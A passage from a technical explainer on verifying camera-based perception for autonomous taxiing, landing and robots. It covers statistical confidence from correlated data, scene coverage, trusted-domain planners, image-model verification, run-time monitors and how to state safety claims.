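Frames from one run usually share the same weather, even when they cover many positions and headings. If a test team records 1,000 frames on each of 50 days, it has 50,000 frames but only 50 samples of the weather.

Suppose that on none of the 50 days does the weather make the module leave its envelope. If 5.8 percent of all days had weather that did, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of such days is therefore about 5.8 percent. Treating the frames as independent would give a limit of 0.006 percent, almost 1,000 times lower.

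| Independent days, none of them bad | Share of bad days still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Taking more frames per day does not change these figures. Showing that at most 0.1 percent of days are bad would take more than eight years of daily recording, even if consecutive days were independent, which they are not. Fifty July days contain no snow, and a week of fog gives less information than seven foggy days from different months. The team should spread its recording days over the whole year.

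Extra frames help somewhat in estimating the average conformance rate. If m is the number of frames per day and r is the correlation between failures in two frames from the same day, N frames estimate the rate about as precisely as N/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent frames. With 1,000 frames per day, the 50,000 frames are equivalent to about 500 independent frames if r is 0.1, and to 50 if r is 1.

In a simulator, engineers can sample a new environment for every image, as Li and colleagues did for their 40,000 landing samples. Their 98.6 percent conformance rate on simulated landings, however, comes from only 30 environments, because each landing took place in a single environment. Engineers can use these landings to see how perception performs throughout an approach in the same light, which they can't do with single images from separate environments.

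### Vehicles, markings and buildings

An engineer can space samples along the scale of light intensity and bound the error between them, but scene content has no natural scale. There is no halfway point between a baggage tug and a snowplough, and a small change in a runway marking might matter more than a large change in a building. Scene contents are also difficult to list. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) includes visibility, precipitation, sensor noise, runway slope and fixed obstacles among the conditions for a landing system, and notes that such a list "could be infinite" depending on its level of detail.

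One approach is to list categories and test combinations of them. Suppose the engineer chooses five features (nearby vehicles, markings, surface, buildings and edge lights), each with four types. Testing all 1,024 combinations with a full 400-image grid for each takes 409,600 images. Covering every pair of types from different features takes only 16 well-chosen scenes, or 6,400 images. Covering every combination of three types from different features takes 64 scenes, or 25,600 images.

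Testing pairs of conditions will find a failure that occurs only when a snowplough and worn markings appear together, but it may miss one that also requires wet asphalt. Each category also varies, so one yellow snowplough does not represent all snowploughs. Some causes of failure may not be on the list at all. For example, the TaxiNet testers had not listed the aircraft's shadow, and they discovered its effect only because the simulator drew shadows.

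Procedural generation uses a program to assemble random scenes from a library of objects and textures. It can produce thousands of independent scenes, so the rule for random environments applies, and if 299 scenes produce no failure, the share of bad scenes is at most 1 percent. This limit applies only to scenes generated by the program. If the module fails only near snowploughs, and they appear in 1 percent of generated scenes but 5 percent of scenes at the real airport, the real failure rate is five times the rate in the generated scenes. The generated scenes also never include objects missing from the library.

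Generative image models learn from photographs, so their scenes can look more realistic. Some reconstruct a real place and render it from new viewpoints, as Li and colleagues did with their laboratory for the drone study. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* calls the soundness of such reconstructions an open question. The models may leave out anything that is rare or absent in the photographs, and can put things in the wrong place. If the model draws the centreline 0.3 m from where the label puts it, a measured error of 0.8 m could be a true error of 1.1 m. Even a proof that covers everything the model can generate has these limitations.

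Photographs taken in operation include things that nobody thought to list, but only those present at the time. Images from one airport also share buildings, just as frames from one day share weather, so even a million of them count as one sample of airport scenery. If the module could not handle the scenery at 77 percent of airports, it would still handle both of two randomly chosen airports about 5 percent of the time. Good results at Heathrow and O'Hare would therefore be weak evidence about airports in general.

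Real images can help estimate how much a list of categories leaves out. Suppose the engineer identifies the vehicle nearest the runway in 1,000 independently chosen scenes, and 12 types of vehicle each appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to calculate the probability of meeting something new, divides 12 by 1,000. This gives a chance of about 1.2 percent that the nearest vehicle in the next scene will be of a type not found in the first 1,000, but it does not show whether the module can handle that vehicle.

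### Checking whether a model still holds elsewhere

An engineer who has verified a system in one environment may want to use it in another without repeating the whole analysis. In the same 2025 study, Peper and colleagues calculate how likely it is that a model built in one environment also describes perception in the new one. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the states into tiles, and record how often perception produces each range of estimates in each tile. Calculate a confidence interval for each of these frequencies.
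2. Use a program called a model checker to find the lowest probability of success that is compatible with all the intervals.
3. Collect runs in the new environment, and use Bayes' theorem to calculate which frequencies are plausible there.
4. For each tile, calculate the probability that the new frequencies lie inside the original intervals.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 estimates in a tile are accurate in the original environment. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of accurate estimates runs from 82.4 to 95.1 percent. If 90 of 100 estimates are also accurate in the new environment, the probability that the new rate lies inside this interval is about 96 percent, assuming all rates were equally plausible beforehand. The probability falls to about 72 percent if only 85 are accurate, and to almost zero if only 60 are.

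Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a point whose position it can only estimate. They created new environments by adding a constant offset to the estimates.

| Environment | Offset | Successful runs | Median probability that the model still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four data sets | 0 | 100% | 65–78% |
| Changed, ten settings | 2.45 to 3.00 | 2.5–50.5% | 0% |

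The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the changed environments were easy to recognise because at least 49 percent of runs failed in each. The comparison left out smaller offsets, where the researchers could not conclusively tell whether the original model still applied. A light mist might cause this kind of intermediate change. The agent also had no camera. A second experiment used noisy images of a car on a hill, but its validation runs had the same noise level as the original data.

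The confidence for the whole system is the median over the tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few new data give very low values even when the model is valid. But almost half the tiles can have a low probability without affecting the median, and a vehicle might pass through those tiles on every run. A low median is a useful sign that something has changed, but a safety guarantee needs the model to hold in all the tiles. If the model had an independent 99.9 percent probability of holding in each of the car's 1,008 tiles, the probability that it held in all of them would be only 36 percent.

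The model also draws a new environment at every time step, so it can greatly underestimate the risk from persistent weather. Suppose fog is present 10 percent of the time and always makes perception fail, and five failures in a row cause an accident. If the weather is drawn independently at each step, the probability of failing at five given steps is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the weather stays the same for the whole run, the probability is one in ten.

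### What aviation guidance asks of the data

According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also starts from a declared operational design domain, which should define the conditions in which the learned component must work and guide how engineers select, collect and prepare the data.

*LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of data sets for vision-based landing, gives an example of such a domain. It covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold. The aircraft may be up to 3 degrees to either side of the approach line, which is 314 m at the start of this stretch and 15 m at the end. The domain also specifies the aircraft's orientation and the types of airport and runway, and includes factors such as time of day and weather.

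*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* describes the sequence of steps in the aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983. Experts who know how operators will use the system first define its operating environment, and AI specialists then define the corresponding range of images. Li and colleagues instead start from the module's performance and use it to find acceptable conditions. An engineer needs both approaches, because an airline cannot schedule its landings around an irregular set of light intensities and sun angles. If the accepted region does not cover the conditions the airline needs, the engineer has to improve the module.

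EASA wrote in 2021 that assurance should focus on making sure data are complete and representative, and that the main challenge is guaranteeing that training on sampled data carries over to unseen operational data (reported in Aviation Today, 2021). EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* describes a two-year project that included work on methods for checking both qualities and for handling corner cases.

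In statistical terms, a complete data set includes every relevant part of the domain, and a representative one contains conditions in the proportions that occur in operation. Completeness therefore supports a worst-case claim, and representativeness supports a claim about probability. Neither definition sets the number of images needed, which depends on the slope bound and the covering radius for a worst-case claim and on the number of independent environments for a claim about probability.

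The two qualities can conflict. Suppose glare occurs 1 percent of the time, and the module fails half the time in glare and never otherwise. A representative data set gives a conformance rate of 99.5 percent, but only 1 percent of its images show glare. If the engineer instead takes equally many images in each of ten conditions, one of which is glare, the measured rate is 95 percent. This data set can still serve both purposes if the engineer knows how often each condition occurs, because weighting each condition's conformance rate by its frequency gives the operational rate: 0.01 × 50 percent + 0.99 × 100 percent = 99.5 percent.

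EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments had closed in March but had not yet been answered. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. If no crew is on board to notice glare or fog, the aircraft's instruments or a remote operator would have to detect that the aircraft is leaving its accepted conditions.

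## What a proof can say about regions without samples

Every data set has gaps. It may have no images from the edge of the runway, from headings the test pilot never reached, or from wet days. A safety proof can still cover such a region, but what it establishes there depends on what the engineer assumes about the perception error.

Suppose the test team in the taxiing example could take images only within 5 m of the centreline, although the square extends 10 m on either side. The engineer can treat the states beyond 5 m in several ways.

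### Options for a region with no data

The easiest option is to extend the fitted envelope. Suppose the fitted error limit is 0.3 m plus 0.05 m for every metre from the centreline. The formula gives 0.55 m at the edge of the data and 0.8 m at the edge of the square, so the error appears to stay within the tolerance of 1.0 m. But if the centreline leaves the camera's view at 8 m, the real error beyond that point could be 3 m. The proof then establishes safety only if the formula holds out to 10 m, and the engineer has no evidence that it does. A regression formula has a value at every state, so software will compute a reachable set from it without warning that the set extends beyond the sampled states.

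A slope bound gives a more cautious extension. If the error is at most 0.55 m at the edge of the data, 5 m from the centreline, and rises by at most 0.2 m per metre beyond it, the error stays within the tolerance up to 7.25 m from the centreline. This theorem also assumes that the slope bound holds beyond the data. Images from within 5 m cannot show whether the line leaves the camera's view at 6 m or at 8 m.

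The engineer can instead assume that the module may return any estimate where there are no data. Conformance then holds automatically, and a successful proof means the aircraft is safe whatever the module does there. Usually, though, the reachable set becomes too large for the proof to succeed. In the taxiing dynamics that Akinwande and colleagues give, an aircraft with a 5 m wheelbase moving at 5 m/s turns at tan φ radians per second, where φ is the steering angle. If φ can reach 30 degrees, an aircraft 5 m from the centreline and pointing straight ahead could exceed a heading of 30 degrees after 0.9 seconds and leave the runway after 2.0 seconds.

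Allowing any estimate works better where perception has little influence. The braking system that Dreossi and colleagues tested uses radar within 30 m, so a proof could allow any camera output at those distances.

Another option is a cell-by-cell probability model like the one in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, whose Clopper–Pearson intervals are exact for counts. If none of 100 estimates in a cell is inaccurate, the 95 percent interval for the rate of inaccurate estimates runs from 0 to 3.6 percent. If the cell has no estimates, the interval runs from 0 to 100 percent. The paper's algorithm computes intervals only for combinations of cell and estimate that occur in the data, so the engineer must add intervals for the other combinations, because treating them as impossible would understate the risk.

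The theorem then gives a lower bound on the share of safe runs, calculated with the worst value in every interval. If up to 4 percent of runs enter cells without data, and a wrong estimate there causes an accident, the guarantee cannot exceed 96 percent. A cell that the vehicle rarely enters therefore lowers the guarantee only slightly, whereas it could make a worst-case proof fail.

The last option is to keep the system out of the unsampled region. The engineer defines a trusted domain in which the envelope holds and proves that every run starting in a suitable part of it stays in the domain. The proof does not cover runs that start anywhere else.

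### Building a trusted domain

Chou and colleagues designed a planner that keeps a robot inside such a domain. They require the robot's state to lie in three sets at once:

- **D_r** contains the states whose camera-visible variables lie within the ranges of the training images. Variables that the camera does not reveal, such as speed, can take any value.
- **D_c** contains the states where the controller can bring the robot back towards its planned path.
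- **D_e** contains the states where the state estimator, which combines the camera's estimates with a model of the dynamics, converges to the true state.

The environment must also lie within the range covered by the training images. In the car example, the environment consists of the sideways positions of five obstacles, which the planner must know in advance. The training images cover an area 13.5 m long and 5 m wide and headings within 60 degrees of straight ahead. The controller and estimator add a speed range of 2 to 5 m/s.

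Besides the tube around the planned path, called the tracking tube, the planner computes an estimation tube, which limits how far the robot's estimate might be from the true state. In simplified form, the distance d from the planned path changes at a rate of at most

−λ·d + L·e + w

where e is the estimation error, λ is the rate at which the controller corrects deviations, L measures how strongly estimation errors disturb the controller, and w allows for disturbances to the dynamics. For the car, λ is 2.5, L is 3.28 and w is 0.05. If e stayed at 0.2, the tube would settle at (3.28 × 0.2 + 0.05)/2.5 = 0.28, in the scaled distance that the method uses. A similar formula for e contains the perception error bound, so a larger bound widens both tubes.

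These formulas hold only inside the trusted domain, so the planner checks each piece of the path before accepting it:

1. Choose a point that the plan can already reach, and try a random command for a random length of time.
2. Compute both tubes along the resulting segment, using one of the three perception error bounds described earlier.
3. Check that the tubes stay within the size limits for which L was estimated.
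4. Check that every state in the tracking tube is safe and lies in D_r and D_c.
5. Check that every estimate the robot might form lies in D_c and D_e.
6. Keep the segment if it passes all the checks and discard it otherwise. Repeat until the tracking tube lies entirely inside the goal region.

The check in step 5 is needed because the controller acts on the estimate, not the true state. If the estimate is outside D_c, the controller might have no valid command, even if the robot is inside D_c.

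In the taxiing example, suppose the trusted domain ends 8 m from the centreline and the tracking tube extends 1.5 m on either side of the path. The planner could accept a path 6 m from the centreline, because the aircraft would stay within 7.5 m. It would reject a path at 7 m, even though the path itself lies inside the domain.

### The car, quadrotor and arm experiments

Chou and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated robots and compared it with a version that ignored the limits of the trusted domain. The table gives the average error at the end of a run divided by the error at the start, so a ratio above 1 means the error grew.

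| System | Domain checks | Tracking-error ratio | Estimation-error ratio | Runs that left the estimation tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | 0.175 | 0.032 | 0 of 150 |
| Car | No | 17.49 | 143.4 | 101 of 150 |
| Quadrotor | Yes | 0.151 | 0.029 | 0 of 150 |
| Quadrotor | No | 39.30 | 52.64 | 76 of 150 |
| Arm | Yes | 0.0002 | 0.053 | 0 of 100 |
| Arm | No | 0.0002 | 0.145 | 44 of 100 |

The car's tracking error shrank on average to 0.175 of its starting value with the checks, but grew to 17.49 times its starting value without them. Few individual runs were close to the second average, because some diverged much further than others (the standard deviation is 79.86). The number of runs that left the tracking tube is better evidence, and it was 90 of 150 without the checks. In one crash, the plan left the area covered by the training images, the perception error rose, and first the estimate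 and then the car became unstable.

The quadrotor moved in a vertical plane, and its perception network was trained on 140,000 images of 48 by 48 pixels. Without the checks, its plans went outside the positions covered by the training images. They also included turns so sharp that the velocities left D_c and D_e, so checking the image data alone would not have been enough.

A second comparison planner assumed perfect estimates when it computed its tubes. With this planner, the car left its tracking tube in 60 of 150 runs, and the quadrotor left its tube in 142 of 150.

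The seven-joint robot arm had to estimate the rubber duck's orientation to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in each of three angles. It succeeded in all 100 runs with the checks and in 79 without them. The tracking error was the same in both cases because the arm's controller did not use the estimated orientation. When the arm stayed still, it succeeded in only 7 runs. The planner had used the error bound to find movements that brought the duck into positions where perception was more accurate, as well as to restrict the path.

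Planning before the run took an average of 2.5 minutes for the car, 6 minutes for the quadrotor and 45 seconds for the arm. None of the 150 car runs had a violation, which gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of runs from the same distribution would leave the tubes. All the images came from a simulator, and the researchers note that transferring the perception network to a real robot would take further work.

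### The constants behind the theorem

Chou and colleagues prove that the robot reaches its goal safely if the constants they estimated from data are valid. These constants are:

- the effect of estimation errors on the controller (L in the formula above)
- the sensitivity of the perception network to noise in the image
- the constants in the chosen perception error bound, which may be a maximum error, a slope bound, or a slope bound and a measure of the gaps between samples

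The car needed four estimated constants because its images were noisy and its bound used both a slope and a gap measure. The quadrotor needed two and the arm one. If the estimates are independent and each has 95 percent confidence, the probability that all are valid is 81 percent for the car, 90 percent for the quadrotor and 95 percent for the arm.

The theorem also requires known dynamics, bounded disturbances, and bounded initial errors. For the car, correct constants are not enough, because the planner allows paths close to the edge of the sampled domain, where its local-maximum bound can be too low.

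### Computing over every image in a cell

Some methods avoid gaps between samples by bounding what the system can do from any state in a cell. They require a model that gives the image for each state. The software bounds the images the cell can produce, then the commands those images can cause, and finally the next states.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build each image from separate objects that move in simple ways. One of their examples is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The first link rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates about the end of the first. If the first joint's angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees and the second's between 10 and 13 degrees, the method proceeds as follows:

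1. For each link, compute a lower and an upper limit on the brightness of every pixel, as linear functions of the link's rotation and position.
2. Combine the links and the background into limits on the complete image.
3. Pass these limits through the neural network to get a range of commands.
4. Pass the range of commands through the dynamics to get a box that contains every possible next state.
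5. Repeat from step 1 with the new box.

Linear functions preserve some of the connection between pixels. A fixed range for each pixel would also allow images in which the link appears in several positions at once, and the range of commands would be much wider.

Estornell and colleagues tested the method on a swinging pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and Acrobot. For colour images of 25 by 25 pixels, computing the image limits for one step took 0.4 seconds for the pendulum, 4.8 for the cart and 4.9 for Acrobot. For 100 by 100 pixels, it took 4.3, 17.3 and 26.2 seconds. At 26.2 seconds per cell, one step would take about three days for a grid of 10,000 Acrobot cells.

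The computed sets contained every sampled state and stayed useful for several steps, but they grew looser with time and were often looser for larger images. The method also needs a scene that separates into objects with known movements, which suits a simulated arm better than a real runway with shadows and reflections. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) addresses more realistic scenes, represented as many small coloured blobs fitted to photographs. It computes limits on every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions.

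### Verifying a learned image generator

Akinwande and colleagues instead train a neural network to generate the images. Their main test is a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance to the obstacle, up to 60 m, and the car's speed, up to 30 m/s. They divide these ranges into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The colour image generator takes the distance, the speed and the sun's altitude as inputs. They compute limits over each whole cell and every sun altitude from 0 to 90 degrees.

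They first simulate 5,000 random cases in each cell. If any case ends in a collision, they count the whole cell as unsafe. For the remaining cells, they compute the range of possible images, distance estimates, braking commands and next states, step by step, until the car must have stopped. If the computed range becomes too wide to tell whether the cell is safe, they split the cell or work backwards from the collision states.

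| Images | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | New procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | New procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Both greyscale results use an older image generator. The new procedure decided every cell and spent nearly all of its computing time on those the earlier verifier had left undecided. On the colour images, 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells had not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

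Most of the unsafe cells provide little information about perception. With the paper's constants, full braking decelerates the car at 7.9 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. In about 32 percent of the grid, even full braking could not prevent a collision.

The older generator varies its images with four random numbers that have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting conditions the greyscale proof covers. The colour proof covers a stated range of sun altitudes, but not fog, rain or other vehicles, because its generator has no inputs for them.

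The need for a proof can also affect the choice of perception network. The original colour benchmark used an attention network, which relates distant parts of an image to one another. Its average distance error was 0.17 m, but the procedure could verify only 10 cells in 10 GPU-hours. A simpler convolutional network had a larger average error, 0.38 m, but the procedure verified 120 cells in the same time. The colour results in the table are for the simpler network.

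### When the image model is wrong

Whole-cell methods leave no gaps between states, so they need no covering radius for the generated images. The remaining uncertainty is how closely these images match the camera's. Akinwande and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee relating their generator's images to the camera's, and they trained and tested the generator only on simulated images.

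On colour images held out of training, the new generator scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and an older generator scored 0.489. The new generator's root-mean-square pixel error was 0.118, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new generator is better, but these scores do not bound the perception error. A small difference in the pixels that show a lane marking could change the estimate more than a large difference in the sky.

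Like a fitted error curve, a generator can extrapolate, producing images even for states far from its training data. The training runs for the colour generator started between 5 and 60 m from the obstacle, while the verified grid begins at 0 m. Cars came closer as they braked, but the number of training images at very short distances depends on how those runs ended.

An engineer can account for the mismatch by measuring it in the units of the safety proof. In the taxiing example, suppose the computed error is at most 0.7 m for every generated image. The engineer takes real images on a 1 m grid and finds that estimates from real and generated images of the same state differ by at most 0.2 m. If this difference changes by at most 0.1 m per metre, it could be up to 0.05 m larger between grid points. The real error is then at most 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.95 m. This calculation still depends on samples,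 a covering radius and a slope bound, although the slope may be smaller than that of the perception error.

### Checking the domain during a run

Even if a proof shows that the vehicle stays inside its trusted domain, a gust or a change in the weather may break the proof's assumptions. A run-time monitor checks for signs of this and can switch to a fallback, such as braking.

The monitor cannot observe the vehicle's true state, so it needs a reverse envelope like that of Miao and colleagues, which bounds the true state given the estimate. In the taxiing example, an estimate of 8.5 m from the centreline means the true distance is between 7.5 and 9.5 m, so the aircraft is inside the square. If the estimate is 9.3 m, the true distance could be 10.3 m, which is outside the square.

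The monitor must act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the aircraft travels at 5 m/s, points 30 degrees outwards and can slow down by 2 m/s². It needs 6.25 m to stop, which moves it 3.125 m sideways. Between images taken 0.05 seconds apart, it moves another 0.125 m sideways. With 1.0 m allowed for the perception error, the monitor must start braking once the estimate exceeds 10 − 1.0 − 3.125 − 0.125 = 5.75 m.

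This check is sound if the aircraft starts inside the domain, its heading stays within 30 degrees and the environment remains one that the envelope covers. The aircraft must then pass through states where its estimates are still reliable before it can leave the domain. But if glare makes the module place an aircraft at 2 m when it is at 9 m, the monitor does not detect the error.

A separate instrument avoids this dependence. A satellite receiver can check the position, a clock can give the sun's angle, and a rain sensor can detect wet weather. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call this operational design domain monitoring and point out that conditions may lie inside the domain but outside the distribution of the training data. For example, a domain may include both rain and darkness even though the team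 never took images on a rainy night. A monitor that checks rain and light separately would raise no alarm on such a night.

Dario and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of monitor, which can use the image or the network's response to it. An out-of-distribution monitor flags images unlike the training data, for instance by measuring how well a second network can reconstruct them. An out-of-model-scope monitor is meant to predict whether the perception network will make an error. Unfamiliarity only roughly predicts error, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

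A monitor cannot detect a problem that does not change its inputs. Suppose workers repaint the runway centreline 3 m to the left. An aircraft on the new line may get the same image as it would have on the old one. If it does, any monitor that uses only the current image must give the same answer in both cases. Earlier images may not help if the whole line has moved. Comparing the position from a satellite receiver with a map of the runway could reveal the difference.

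Imperfect detection also limits what a proof can claim. Suppose an image monitor detects 95 percent of images from outside the sampled domain and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of images from inside it. At 20 images per second, it would raise about 12 false alarms a minute. The 95 percent figure comes from the unusual images that the testers tried, and the monitor may be worse at detecting a new kind of object. An engineer can use the 95 percent figure in a claim about probability only if the test images represent the unusual images met in operation.

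The controller can also become more cautious instead of raising an alarm. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) widens the margin for perception error as the network's measured uncertainty grows. This needs no new labels or advance knowledge of the unfamiliar images, but its assurance is empirical. If the measured uncertainty is low when the error is large, the margin would be too narrow.

### How to state the claim

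A proof about a model applies to a real vehicle only if its assumptions hold in operation. For *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance published between 2014 and 2024. They gave each assumption one or more labels, and 53.8 percent of the labels concerned the model, while only 8.5 percent concerned sensing and perception. Safety was the most common guarantee. They caution that some authors may have left out assumptions because of page limits.

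The survey recommends that researchers state the set of starting states, the required quality of sensing and perception, and any properties they assume of a neural network, such as a slope bound. For random quantities, it suggests a nested form:

P_data[ P_run(safe) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over future runs, at most a fraction α of which may be unsafe. The outer probability is over the data collection, since the collected data may be misleading with probability at most δ. If a report gives only one number, such as "99 percent safe", readers can't tell which of the two probabilities it describes.

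The table applies these recommendations to two possible claims about the taxiing aircraft, with invented results.

| Item | Worst-case claim | Claim about probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The aircraft stays in the square in every run | At least 99% of runs stay inside the envelope and therefore in the square |
| Starting states | Within 5 m of the centreline and 10° of straight ahead | The same range, drawn at random |
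| Domain | Positions within 10 m, headings within 30° | The same |
| Environments | Clear sky at noon, dry runway, no other vehicles | Simulated weather based on five years of airport records |
| Distribution | None needed | Independent runs, each with newly drawn weather |
| Evidence | 400 images, covering radius 0.5 m, largest measured error 0.75 m, label error up to 0.1 m | 688 complete runs, none of which left the envelope |
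| Slope assumption | At most 0.2 m per metre throughout the square | None |
| Confidence | About 97.5% that the slope bound is correct | 99.9% |
| Excluded | All other light and weather, and states outside the square | Scenery missing from the simulator, and real camera images until tests show that they match |

Both claims also require the reachable set computed from the starting states to stay inside the square. They apply to one version of the perception network, with the same camera and processing delay as in the tests. The engineer should say how the operators or a monitor will detect each excluded case.

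Li and colleagues also ask for a short sensitivity analysis, which shows how far an assumption can be wrong before the guarantee fails. In the worst-case claim, the measured error and label error add up to 0.85 m. With a slope bound L, the 0.1 m uncertainty in the labelled state and the 0.5 m covering radius add another 0.6 × L metres. At the assumed slope bound of 0.2, the total is 0.97 m. The total reaches the 1.0 m tolerance at a slope bound of 0.25, so the proof fails if the true bound is more than 25% above the assumed one.
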